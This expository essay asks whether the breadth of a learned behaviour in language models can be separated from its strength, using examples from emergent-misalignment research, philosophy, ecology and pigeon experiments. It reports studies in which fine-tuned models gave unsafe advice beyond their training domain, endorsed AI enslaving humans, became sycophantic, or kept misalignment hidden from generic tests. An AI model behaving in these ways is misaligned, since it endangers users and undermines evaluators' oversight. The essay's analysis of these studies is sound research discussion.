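# Why the breadth of a learned behaviour depends on which similarity metric defines a new case

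## What are the strength and breadth of a learned behaviour, and what makes a case new?

Generalization means applying what was learned in one situation to other situations. Developers of language models depend on it, since a model that could answer only the questions in its training data would be of little use. Unwanted behaviour can also generalize. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained several language models to answer medical questions with unsafe advice. In one training example, a user who wants to stop taking methamphetamine is told that withdrawal is mild and needs no professional support. The models also gave unsafe advice when asked about home repairs, a subject absent from the training data.

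This result can be described as a narrow lesson that spread widely, from medicine to plumbing and wiring, or as one that hardly spread. A question about withdrawal symptoms and a question about a dead socket are both requests for practical advice from someone who could get hurt. If the model handles them as one kind of request, the training covered home repairs from the start. Nobody would call a behaviour broad because a model that learned to give bad advice about fevers also gave bad advice about coughs. Medicine and home repair seem further apart than fevers and coughs, but that is a human judgement about topics, and the training examples aren't labelled by topic.

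A *case* is an input, or a kind of input, on which a learned behaviour may or may not appear. The behaviour's *strength* is how reliably it appears on the training cases, and its *breadth* is how far beyond them it appears. Bad advice about a socket is evidence of breadth if the socket question is a new case, and of strength if it is not.

### What training changes inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the weights through a much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples. Mukherjee and colleagues used 2,048 question-and-answer pairs in their standard run. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, an adjustment that makes a bad medical answer more likely may well change its answers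 to other questions.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way from input to output, vary with the input. One of the models in these experiments has 48 layers. The pattern of activations that a network produces for an input is its *representation* of that input. If two inputs produced identical activations at some layer, everything computed after that layer would also be identical, so researchers study representations to find which distinctions a model draws and which it ignores.

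Those distinctions may not match the labels people use. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note that people describe one such training task as "producing insecure code" and its effect as "being generally evil". They take this mismatch as a sign that intuitive descriptions of the task miss part of what fine-tuning does to the model's representations.

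The usual terms for new cases nevertheless follow the labels. A question is *in-domain* if it falls within the topic area of the training data and *out-of-domain* otherwise. Mukherjee and colleagues sort their safety questions into medicine, extreme sports, cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice, and they count a topic as out-of-domain when the fine-tuning data do not represent it. This is a sensible working rule, but the network may not separate the topics where the labels do.

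The best-known case of unwanted spread is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model becomes harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also answered some harmless questions unrelated to code by recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from an older finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and says the cause of the broad spread is still contested. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ask whether the spread is "emergent" from the perspective of the base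 model, the model before the harmful fine-tuning.

Even a careful experimenter can have trouble saying where the training cases stop. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model that had never had the usual training as an assistant. After fine-tuning on code, it answered every question with code, so they embedded their test questions in a request about a small web application. One possible answer is a line of web code that pops up the message "join my cult". They say this is both insecure code, which the model was taught to write, and misalignment in a new setting, so they advise caution about the absolute rates. To get a count at all, they tightened their filter and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained something harmful beyond the insecure code.

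### Two senses of strength

The simplest measure of strength is a rate, the fraction of a model's answers that show the behaviour. The model answers a set of questions, and a judge (usually another language model) marks each answer. Converting a rate $p$ to *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the scale near its ends. Rates of 50, 90 and 99 per cent become 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the rise from 90 to 99 per cent is slightly larger in log-odds than the rise from 50 to 90. This matters when comparing models that already show the behaviour nearly all the time, because their percentages are close together.

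The measured rate of a behaviour depends on what the judge counts as that behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues scored more than half a million answers on medicine and home repair under two sets of criteria. Of these answers, 25.4 per cent counted as unsafe under their own criteria and 4.3 per cent under the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. So strength figures can be compared only if they were scored under the same criteria.

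Measured strength also depends, less obviously, on which questions are used. Researchers seldom measure strength on the training examples themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues use 256 validation questions about medicine and treat the rate on those as the in-domain rate. This is surely reasonable, but it already involves a judgement of similarity, because it counts medical questions outside the training set as training cases when measuring strength.

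"Strength" can also mean resistance to being undone. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove nearly all the misaligned answers. Training on good health advice, a different domain, worked almost as fast, but the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Whether the behaviour appeared to be gone therefore depended on the test questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes a related result by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that later harmless training can hide emergent misalignment from generic tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training context.

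The term "strength" has long been ambiguous in the study of animal learning. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* cites an experiment on pigeons that assessed "response strength" by both the steady rate of responding and its resistance to change. These two measures can move in opposite directions. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that, according to behavioural momentum theory, the rate of a response depends on how the response relates to reward, while its persistence depends on the total reward available in the surroundings. Free food should therefore make an animal respond less often but give up less easily. Language models may not follow the same law, but the example is reason enough to reserve the unqualified term "strength" for the rate and to use "resistance" for resistance to change.

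### Metrics and measures

Breadth also hides two questions, and they need different tools.

A *similarity metric* is a rule that gives the distance between any two cases. Topic labels supply a crude one: distance zero within a topic, one between topics. By that rule home repair, cooking and medieval poetry are all equally far from medicine. A finer rule might count shared words. Li and colleagues use activations. They average the activations of the training prompts to get a central point $\bar h$, and for a new prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$ they compute

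$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar h\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The same formula gives an *activation distance* between any two prompts, and Li and colleagues use the distance to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. (A mathematician would withhold the word "metric" from it. A true metric never makes a detour shorter than the direct route, and this formula does: two steps of 45 degrees cost about 0.29 each, while the single step of 90 degrees costs 1. The angle itself has no such defect and ranks pairs in the same order.)

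Under a given similarity metric, a *covered case* is one that lies within a cut-off distance of the training cases, and a *novel case* is one that lies farther away. Researchers have to choose the cut-off as well as the metric. They can also skip the cut-off and plot how often the behaviour appears against distance from the training cases. Psychologists call this curve a *generalization gradient*.

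A *measure over cases* is a rule for how much each case counts when computing a share. A country can be mostly urban by population and mostly rural by area, and both figures are correct. Similarly, a model's score on a test depends on how the questions are weighted. The main test of Wang and colleagues has 44 questions, including ten about health and five about power-seeking. Suppose one model misbehaves on all the health questions and no others, and a second does the same with the power-seeking questions. If each question counts equally, the first scores 23 per cent and the second 11. If each of the test's eight categories counts equally instead, both score 12.5 per cent.

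Wang and colleagues trained some of their models on bad health advice and others on bad advice about car maintenance, then gave each model a single score on a test meant to measure breadth. The test's ten health questions are in-domain by topic for a health-trained model, so part of that model's score measures strength instead. This doesn't happen with the car-trained models, because no category of the test concerns cars.

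"The behaviour reaches far" is a claim about distance, so it needs a metric. "The behaviour covers most cases" is a claim about a share, so it needs a measure. Write $p(x)$ for the rate at which the behaviour appears on case $x$. One way to make the two claims exact is

$$\text{reach} = \max\{\,d(x) : p(x) \ge \theta\,\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the training cases, $\theta$ is the lowest rate that counts as the behaviour appearing, and the weights $w(x)$ add up to one. No weights occur in the first formula and no distances in the second.

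Coverage and reach do not determine each other. Suppose a model gives bad advice on every health question and good advice on everything else, and is used in a clinic where nine in ten questions are about health. Its coverage is 90 per cent, but its reach, measured by topic, is zero. If the model also gave bad advice about heraldry, which no patient ever asks about, its reach would rise sharply without changing its coverage. Many everyday claims about breadth depend on both a metric and a measure. An "out-of-domain misalignment rate" uses a metric to decide which cases are new and a measure to average over them, but people who report one rarely state either as a choice.

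### Two forms of the thesis

The thesis under examination comes in a weak form and a strong form.

The weak form is that breadth is undefined until someone specifies a metric or a measure. For example, the question of how broadly the medical lesson spread is incomplete without one. Breadth can still be a good quantity once the question is complete. The weak form would be much less interesting if all reasonable metrics and measures agreed about which behaviours are broad and which are narrow, because the choice between them would then hardly matter.

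In its strong form, the claim is that separating breadth from strength is ill-posed, meaning that there is no definite answer to how much of each a behaviour has. The argument is that strength concerns the training cases and any others similar enough to count as one of them, while breadth concerns the rest. A similarity metric and its cut-off determine which cases belong to each group. Changing the metric or cut-off can therefore turn the same bad answer about the same socket from evidence of breadth into evidence of strength, with no change in the model. On this argument, the model's behaviour alone cannot settle how much of each there is.

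Work on fine-tuning can be used to support both sides, though neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Li and colleagues argue for either. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models in sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, and it carried over so readily that "the OOD domains behave as if they are ID" (out-of-domain and in-domain). Here the line between in-domain and out-of-domain seems to be in the wrong place. But they also name two targets for control, the strength of what a model learns and the breadth of its spread, which makes sense only if the two are different.

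The strong form's conclusion does not follow from its premise. The line between old and new cases could have been drawn elsewhere, but this does not show that strength and breadth are confused once it is drawn. If two models match in strength under a fixed metric and cut-off but differ in breadth, then strength and breadth are separable under that metric, even if not under others. A defender of the strong form can reply that fixing the line only hides the arbitrariness, since someone had to choose it. That reply works only if there is no reason to prefer one line over another. The way the model itself sorts its inputs might provide a reason, and so might the purpose of the inquiry.

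## Why can the same behaviour be broad under one metric and narrow under another?

Two reasonable metrics can rank the same behaviours in opposite orders, as a small example grid with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a model's inputs vary across four languages and four topics. Each list has a fixed order, in which English is three steps from Thai and medicine is three steps from gardening. Developers fine-tune two models on bad medical advice in English. Afterwards, model A gives bad medical advice in all four languages but good advice on every other topic. Model B gives bad advice on all four topics in English but good advice in every other language.

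| | Medicine | Nutrition | Cooking | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | A and B (training cell) | B | B | B |
| Dutch | A | neither | neither | neither |
| Greek | A | neither | neither | neither |
| Thai | A | neither | neither | neither |

Both models give bad advice every time in the training cell, so they are equally strong. Now let a language step cost 3 and a topic step cost 1, and let a cell's distance from the training cell be the total cost of getting there:

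$$d = 3 \times \text{language steps} + 1 \times \text{topic steps}.$$

Model A's farthest bad answers are about medicine in Thai, at distance 9, and Model B's are about gardening in English, at distance 3. By this metric, A's behaviour reaches three times as far as B's. If the lengths of a language step and a topic step are swapped, A's reach drops to 3 and B's rises to 9, although both models still give exactly the same answers. A reaches farther whenever a language step is even slightly longer than a topic step, and B reaches farther whenever it is shorter.

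There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) examined language models that see examples of a task in one language and then do the task in another. How well performance carried over correlated only weakly with the linguistic similarity of the two languages, and more strongly with how close together they lay in the model's last layer. The size of the effect varied with the task and the model. The examples were placed in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights, so the results can't be applied directly to fine-tuning. But they do make it more plausible that a linguist and someone working from activations could assign quite different distances to the same pair of languages.

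### Charging the same for every difference

In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller found a problem with measuring similarity by counting differences and weighting them all equally. His example came from a debate about how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes it.

Suppose we describe the weather by whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and today it is all three. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" makes two, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. We could instead describe the weather by whether it is hot, *minnesotan* and *arizonan*, where minnesotan means both hot and rainy or neither, and arizonan means both hot and windy or neither. These three features describe the weather as completely as the original three, and today's weather has all of them. But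 "cold, rainy and windy" now becomes "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", which makes three mistakes instead of one. "Cold, dry and windy" again makes two, and "cold, dry and still" makes only one, because it becomes "cold, minnesotan and arizonan".

The same reversal can happen to breadth if a training case takes the place of the actual weather and other kinds of prompt take the place of the forecasts. Under the old features, a behaviour that has spread only to the "cold, rainy and windy" prompts is narrower than one that has spread only to the "cold, dry and still" prompts. Under the new features, it is broader. Every difference counts as 1 under both sets of features, so the reversal comes from the choice of which features to count.

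"Minnesotan" may be a silly word, but logic alone doesn't show this, because "rainy" can be defined from "hot" and "minnesotan" in exactly the way that "minnesotan" was defined from "hot" and "rainy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two live replies. Some philosophers hold that certain features are real and the rest are artificial. Others deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities, because they think a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are next to it.

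Denying the translation helps little with language models, because a prompt is the same string of text, and the model gives the same answer to it, however anyone describes it. The appeal to real features is more promising, because a network computes particular features of its inputs and researchers can look for them.

### Comparisons that survive a change of metric

How often a model shows a behaviour in each case does not depend on the similarity metric. For example, a researcher can measure how often model A gives a bad answer to a particular Thai question about a child's fever without deciding how far Thai is from English.

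Some comparisons of breadth are equally safe. Suppose model C gives bad advice wherever A does and also on nutrition in English. No choice of step costs can make C's reach smaller than A's, because every case that A's reach depends on is also available to C. In general, if

$$p_C(x) \ge p_A(x) \quad \text{for every case } x,$$

then C is at least as broad as A in both senses defined earlier. Any case where A's rate meets the threshold $\theta$ is one where C's rate meets it, so C's maximum distance can't be smaller. And each term $w(x)\,p(x)$ in the coverage sum is at least as large for C, as long as no weight is negative. The phrase "at least" matters. With language steps at 3 and topic steps at 1, C's extra cell lies at distance 1, so both models have a reach of 9. If nobody ever asks about nutrition in English, their coverage by user traffic is the same as well.

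Other ways of summarizing the distances can break this rule. Ecology provides an example, because ecologists also measure breadth, in their case the range of hosts or foods that a species uses. *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment* studies parasitoids, insects whose young develop on or in other insects and kill them. It argues against only counting the genera that a parasitoid attacks, because a count treats three genera in one subfamily the same as three genera in three families. So it also uses an index that averages the taxonomic distance over all pairs of hosts, where the distance is 1 for a pair in the same genus, 2 for a pair in the same family and 3 for a pair in the same order.

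Unlike a count of hosts, the average distance between them can fall when a parasitoid gains a host. A parasitoid with two hosts that share only an order scores 3. If it gains a third host, from the same genus as one of the others, the three pairs have distances 3, 3 and 1, and the average falls to 2.33. Average distance is useful for measuring how spread out the hosts are, but anyone who uses it to measure breadth has to accept that a behaviour can become narrower by covering more cases.

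Reach is also safe against stretching. If every distance in the grid is squared, A's reach of 9 becomes 81 and B's reach of 3 becomes 9. A used to reach three times as far and now reaches nine times as far, but it is still ahead. Any strictly increasing function of distance has this property, because the farthest case stays the farthest case. "A reaches farther than B" therefore needs only an ordering of cases by their distance from the training case, while "A reaches three times as far" needs a scale as well. (Averages fail here too. A behaviour found at distances 5 and 5 has a higher average than one found at 1 and 8, but after squaring, the averages are 25 and 32.5.)

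Two metrics can reverse a ranking by reach only if they order the cases differently by distance from the training case. Whenever they do, some possible pair of behaviours will change places. Suppose case $x$ is farther from the training case than $y$ under one metric, but closer under another. Then a behaviour that has spread only to $x$ is broader than one that has spread only to $y$ under the first metric and narrower under the second. In the grid, medicine in Thai and gardening in English are two such cases.

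### How a threshold mixes strength into breadth

The models in the grid misbehave either always or never. More often, a behaviour fades with distance. The width of the generalization gradient is then a natural measure of breadth, but it depends on the height at which the curve is measured. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* interprets a wide gradient as a sign that an animal has generalized a lot, and a narrow one as a sign that it discriminates well.

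Suppose the rate of the behaviour at distance $d$ is

$$p(d) = s\,e^{-d/L},$$

where $s$ is the strength, the rate on the training case itself, and $L$ sets how slowly the behaviour fades. (The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed an exponential fall of this kind as a general law for living learners.) If the behaviour counts as present wherever its rate is at least $\theta$, its reach is the distance at which $s\,e^{-d/L} = \theta$, or

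$$\text{reach} = L \ln\frac{s}{\theta}.$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a model with a strength of 0.6 has a reach of $L \ln 2$, or $0.69L$, while an otherwise identical model with a strength of 0.9 has a reach of $L \ln 3$, or $1.10L$. By this measure, the second model's behaviour appears almost 60 per cent broader, although it fades equally quickly with distance. But the distance at which the rate falls to half its value on the training case is $L \ln 2 = 0.69L$ for both models.

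Both figures are correct. A hospital that can tolerate bad advice up to some fixed rate needs to know the reach at that rate, whether the reach is large because the behaviour is strong or because it fades slowly. But a researcher who reports a model as both stronger and broader on this evidence has counted the strength twice.

Changing the threshold can also reverse which of two behaviours is broader under the same metric. For example, a strong behaviour that fades quickly ($s = 0.9$, $L = 1$) reaches farther at a threshold of 0.5 than a weaker one that fades slowly ($s = 0.6$, $L = 2$), with distances of 0.59 and 0.36. At a threshold of 0.3, the weaker behaviour reaches farther, at 1.39 compared with 1.10. The order reverses at a threshold of 0.4, where the two curves cross.

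Something like this may happen in animals. *When time matters* discusses a conditioning experiment by Honey and Hall in which some animals experienced a gap between a signal and the outcome it predicted. Compared with animals trained without the gap, they responded less to that signal but more to another signal that the outcome did not follow. *When time matters* treats this as a possible case of broader generalization, but notes that the animals had met both signals in training, so the experiment did not include a new stimulus.

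One way to remove the effect of strength is to divide by it. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach a panel of a certain length, and the experimenters expressed the time each rat spent near a test panel as a percentage of the time it spent near the training panel. In the exponential formula, this division cancels $s$. But the rats responded more strongly to a panel twice the training length than to the training panel itself, and generally more to longer panels than to shorter ones. A single width, measured outwards from the training panel, would hide most of this pattern.

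*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to emergent misalignment. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers from one domain and measured how much misalignment appeared in others, for six tasks. Tasks that the model had learned well beforehand showed substantially more spread. But a task that is hard to learn may also be hard to misalign, which would leave less misalignment to spread. When the experimenters divided the spread by the misalignment produced in the trained domain, the trend remained but was weaker. So some of the apparent breadth in the raw figures was probably strength, though six tasks is a small sample for judging how much. Whether strength and breadth vary independently in real models more generally is an empirical question that this calculation can't answer.

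### Equal weights and user traffic

Coverage doesn't depend on how steps are weighted, but it does depend on how cells are weighted. If all 16 cells in the grid count equally, models A and B each cover 25 per cent. If cells are weighted by their share of users' questions, and 70 per cent of questions are in English and 10 per cent are about medicine, B covers 70 per cent and A covers 10 per cent. At a hospital in Bangkok where 90 per cent of questions are about medicine and 5 per cent are in English, A would cover 90 per cent and B would cover 5 per cent.

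Ties like the one at 25 per cent occur in practice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests eight models, fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Some of the fine-tuned models have nearly identical overall rates of misalignment but differ a lot in which kinds they show. Weighting the kinds differently could give either model in such a pair the higher overall rate.

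Research on language technology has a formula for moving between equal weights and weights by population. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, give a language $l$ with $n_l$ speakers the weight

$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0$ every language counts equally, and with $\tau = 1$ every speaker does. Most of the technologies they examined scored substantially better by speakers than by languages, as one would expect when the work had gone into a few large languages. *GlobalBench* (2023), a leaderboard built on this formula, uses $\tau = 0.4$ as a compromise. If the four languages in the grid have 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of users and the topics are weighted equally, Model B's coverage is 25 per cent at $\tau = 0$, 43 per cent at $\tau = 0.4$ and 70 per cent at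 $\tau = 1$, while A's stays at 25. The value 0.4 isn't special, but a reader can see it and try another.

Weighting every cell equally still involves a choice, because the result depends on how the cases are divided. If medicine is split into four specialities and the other topics are left alone, the grid has 28 cells. Model A, which gives bad advice in every speciality and every language, now covers 16 of them, or 57 per cent. Model B covers 7, which is still 25 per cent. The two models no longer tie, only because medicine was divided more finely.

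Ecologists have struggled with this for decades. Özkan, Özdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Niche Metric Calculations*, warn that dividing resources into finer categories can change estimates of how broadly each species uses them, and even the species' rank order. They mention an approach by De Cáceres and colleagues that reduces the problem by accounting for similarity between resources. Two very similar categories would then add little more to the estimate than one would. This helps, but it makes the estimate depend on a similarity metric, which the calculation had seemed not to need.

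The metric can change the finding. Krasnov, Grabovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Phylogenetic and functional niche breadth in two taxa of arthropod ectoparasites*, recall earlier work on fleas in which the number of host species did not vary with latitude. But when the researchers measured breadth by how much the hosts differed in traits such as body mass and diet, fleas farther north were less specialized.

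*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pools the test items for each behaviour and weights them equally, because averaging over subsets would give small, noisy subsets too much influence. This is a sound statistical reason, but it is unrelated to which questions users ask or which bad answers would hurt them, so the same weights might be quite wrong for estimating harm.

### How much is left without a choice

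The grid proves part of the weak thesis. The rates at which a behaviour appears in each case do not determine a single number for its breadth or a complete ranking of behaviours from narrow to broad. Both require adding a metric or a measure, and reasonable choices can give different results. But the thesis is wrong if it means that nothing about breadth is defined before that choice. Model C is at least as broad as model A, by reach and by coverage, whatever anyone later decides about languages and topics.

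Only a *partial ordering* remains, which ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as A and B, unranked. Miller's opponents in the debate over truthlikeness also had a partial ordering. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a proposal by Risto Hilpinen that scores theories on two factors and ranks one theory closer to the truth than another only if it does at least as well on both factors and better on at least one. Averaging the two factors makes every pair comparable, but someone then has to justify combining them that way.

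A partial ordering is more useful the more pairs it ranks, but it may rank few. Suppose two models both misbehave in the training cell, and a coin toss decides whether each misbehaves in each of the other 15 cells. The chance that one model's set of cells contains the other's is under 3 per cent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a more drastic result about a proposed measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. They show that the measure is "entirely subjective", because which environments count as simple depends on the choice of a reference computer. Removing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Over all computable environments, no way of acting does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so the partial ordering ranks nothing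 above anything else.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested many image-recognition models on data unlike their training data, including satellite and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on the unfamiliar data too, with exceptions such as one set of tissue images. Where that pattern holds across several tests, the same models tend to lead on all of them, so the weight given to each test makes little difference to the ranking.

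Which of two language models generalises better can depend on the test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two openly available models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The largest versions had similar accuracy on the training task, 89.0 per cent for OPT and 87.4 for OLMo2. On a new test based on science questions, OPT scored 74.7 per cent and OLMo2 scored 53.7, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On another, which used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, OPT scored 48.6 and OLMo2 scored 66.9. These are averages of only three runs with 128 training examples, and some scores varied widely between runs, but the gaps are about 20 points in opposite directions. Across all seven new tests, OPT leads on three and OLMo2 on four. OLMo2 has the higher equally weighted average, 67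 per cent to 63, but OPT is still the better choice for a user who cares mainly about science questions.

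## Can a learner's own sense of similarity be measured without arguing in a circle?

One way to settle the choice of metric is to use the learner's own sense of similarity. If a pigeon pecks at a green light as readily as at the yellow one that used to bring food, then green and yellow are similar for that pigeon, whatever their wavelengths. But the same pecking is the evidence of how broadly the pigeon has generalised the habit. A researcher who builds a metric from that breadth, and then uses the metric to measure the breadth, seems to be arguing in a circle.

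### Counting what two things share

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that counting the properties two things share does not measure how similar they are if every property counts, because every pair of things then gets the same score.

Take four questions, about a fever, a cough, a dead socket and a sonnet. Goodman identifies a property with the class of things that have it, so every way of selecting one or more of the four questions counts as a property. That makes 15 properties. The fever question shares four of them with the cough question, and also four with the socket question:

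| Fever and cough both belong to | Fever and socket both belong to |
|---|---|
| fever, cough | fever, socket |
| fever, cough, socket | fever, socket, cough |
| fever, cough, sonnet | fever, socket, sonnet |
| all four | all four |

If every nonempty class of $n$ things counts as a property, any two of the things share the same number of properties. A class that contains both can include or exclude each of the other $n-2$ things, so the two share $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n - 1$ properties.

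In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a closely related result, the *ugly duckling theorem*. He started with a set of features and counted every predicate that can be built from them using "and", "or" and "not". As long as no two birds have exactly the same features, an ugly duckling shares as many of these predicates with a swan as two swans share with each other. "Minnesotan", from Miller's weather example, is a predicate built this way. Miller's two lists of features gave different answers about which things are closer. Watanabe in effect counted everything on every such list, which removes the disagreement by making all distances equal.

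Counting only the important properties makes some pairs of things more similar than others, but Goodman objects that importance changes with context and interest. He imagines two glasses of colourless liquid and one of red. The colourless two look more alike, but a thirsty person who learns that one is water, the other is hydrochloric acid and the red one is dyed water would group the two glasses of water together. The problem remains even when only pitch is compared. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but a listener might well pair the two Cs.

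Goodman goes further and argues that naming the relevant respect makes the word "similar" redundant. Two questions that are similar in being medical are just two medical questions. This objection is less damaging to a similarity metric than to everyday talk of resemblance, because a metric measures how much cases differ as well as sorting them into groups. "These two arm movements differ by 20 degrees" doesn't reduce to a property that both movements have, although someone still has to choose degrees as the measure.

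These arguments support the weak form of the thesis, since logic alone determines neither a metric nor the breadth of a learned behaviour. But some metrics may still suit a given learner better than others. Goodman and Watanabe conclude that all pairs of objects are equally similar because they give every class equal weight, and it's hard to see how a learner that did this could learn anything.

### Why a learner must have some metric

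The philosopher W. V. Quine made roughly this point in *Natural Kinds* (1969), a few years before Goodman's essay. He credits people with an "innate flair" for sorting things into kinds. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he says that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such "prior spacing of qualities", he argues, no creature could acquire a habit, because all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different.

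If a bird found every pair of stimuli equally similar, one rewarding earthworm would give it no more reason to try a second earthworm than to try a pebble. It could respond either to everything or only to exact repetitions, which rarely occur. Any creature that learns usefully from experience must therefore find some new cases more similar than others before it starts learning.

This argument establishes that the learner has a spacing, but not what the spacing is or that there is only one. In another passage, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine attributes the sense of similarity to natural selection and adds that it changes and "even turns multiple" as a person matures. Scientific theory eventually supplies other standards. A chemist and a child may sort the same white powders differently, and the chemist can probably sort them both ways.

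Quine's animal example also shows the circularity. The evidence that the animal finds a pink ellipse similar to a red circle is that it responds to the ellipse, the response that similarity is supposed to explain.

### What share of cases makes a disposition

A tendency to give bad advice is what philosophers call a *disposition*, which something can have without ever showing it, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. In his lecture *The Passing of the Possible*, Goodman connects dispositions to learning by treating the problem of dispositions and the problem of induction as two aspects of "proceeding from a given set of cases to a wider set".

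A glass can be fragile now even if it wouldn't break when struck, because a device might be set to harden it at the moment of any blow. This is a counterexample to the simplest account of fragility, that a fragile thing would break if struck. David Lewis rejects that account in *Finkish Dispositions* and credits C. B. Martin with the refutation.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, add five more problems. One of them, the "Achilles' heel", bears directly on breadth. A solid concrete block might shatter if something hit one particular spot at one particular angle, but nobody would call it fragile. Similarly, a language model that gives dangerous advice only in reply to one peculiar string of words has hardly acquired a disposition to give dangerous advice.

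Their solution links a disposition to a "suitable proportion" of a set of precise conditionals, as Vetter (2012) describes it in *On linking dispositions and which conditionals?*. The vase is fragile if it would break in enough of the exactly specified cases. This deals with the concrete block and allows fragility to come in degrees.

But a proportion of infinitely many cases has no value without a measure over them. Suppose a vase falls onto a tiled floor from heights of up to two metres, and breaks whenever it falls more than one metre. It breaks in 50 per cent of cases if they are spread evenly over height, but in only 29 per cent if the same drops are weighted evenly over speed at impact, because a one-metre fall already produces 71 per cent of the top speed. The "suitable proportion" is a form of coverage, so it needs weights for the cases.

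Vetter argues that the conditionals have to be maximally specific, each describing a complete world and a position within it. The added detail defines the cases more precisely, but it doesn't provide weights for them, and it vastly increases the number of cases to weigh.

*Natural Kinds and Dispositions* (Rooij and Schulz, 2021) takes up another approach, suggested by Quine, in which a thing has a disposition if it belongs to a natural kind whose members respond in the relevant way under some condition. This avoids the proportion, but we still have to specify the condition. "Gives bad advice when asked about health" and "gives bad advice when asked for practical help" are different dispositions, and knowing what kind of thing a language model is won't tell us which one the training produced.

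Researchers can't choose a learner's own similarity metric the way a hospital can choose a measure to suit its patients, because what a pigeon finds similar is presumably a fact about the pigeon. Psychologists have been trying to measure such facts since the middle of the twentieth century.

### Pigeons and coloured lights

In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published what became the standard experiment on generalization gradients. They trained four groups of pigeons to peck at an illuminated disc for food. Each group's disc was a different colour, at 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (roughly from green to orange). Food came at irregular intervals, so the birds went on pecking for a long time after it stopped. Guttman and Kalish then showed the birds a range of wavelengths in mixed order, with no food, and counted the pecks.

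Each group pecked most at or near its training colour and less at colours on either side. To find out what determined the width of these gradients, Guttman and Kalish compared them with earlier measurements, which showed that pigeons tell some neighbouring wavelengths apart more easily than others. The four gradients had much the same width in nanometres, and the differences among them did not follow those measurements. If generalization were a failure to notice a difference, the gradients should have been wider where pigeons discriminate poorly.

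The birds may have seen the difference and pecked anyway, because the new colour might still have meant food. Or the discrimination figures may have been the problem, since Guttman and Kalish took them from an older experiment with other birds. Either way, a metric built from those figures would have been wrong for predicting how far the pecking spread.

The gradients were also relevant to an older dispute. In 1946, Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued that a dimension such as colour does not exist for an animal until it learns through training to treat different values on that dimension differently. In their view, an animal trained with a single tone hasn't learned that pitch matters, so it responds to any tone.

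If they were right, a flat gradient would be easy to misread. An experimenter who plots responses against pitch would see a behaviour that has spread across several octaves, but it would not have spread by the animal's own sense of similarity, because all the tones would be the same to the animal. This is the strong thesis applied to tones instead of medical questions and dead sockets.

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons had no training in telling one test colour from another, yet their gradients sloped. That counts against Lashley and Wade, but not decisively, because the birds could have learned about colour elsewhere, for instance while picking out grain. In 1960, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison tested pitch instead. One group of pigeons pecked for food while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded continuously. These birds later pecked about equally at tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz. Other pigeons got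 food when the tone was on and none when it was off, and their pecking peaked at about 1,000 hertz. So training produced the slope, as Lashley and Wade would expect, but it had only required the birds to distinguish a tone from silence, not one pitch from another.

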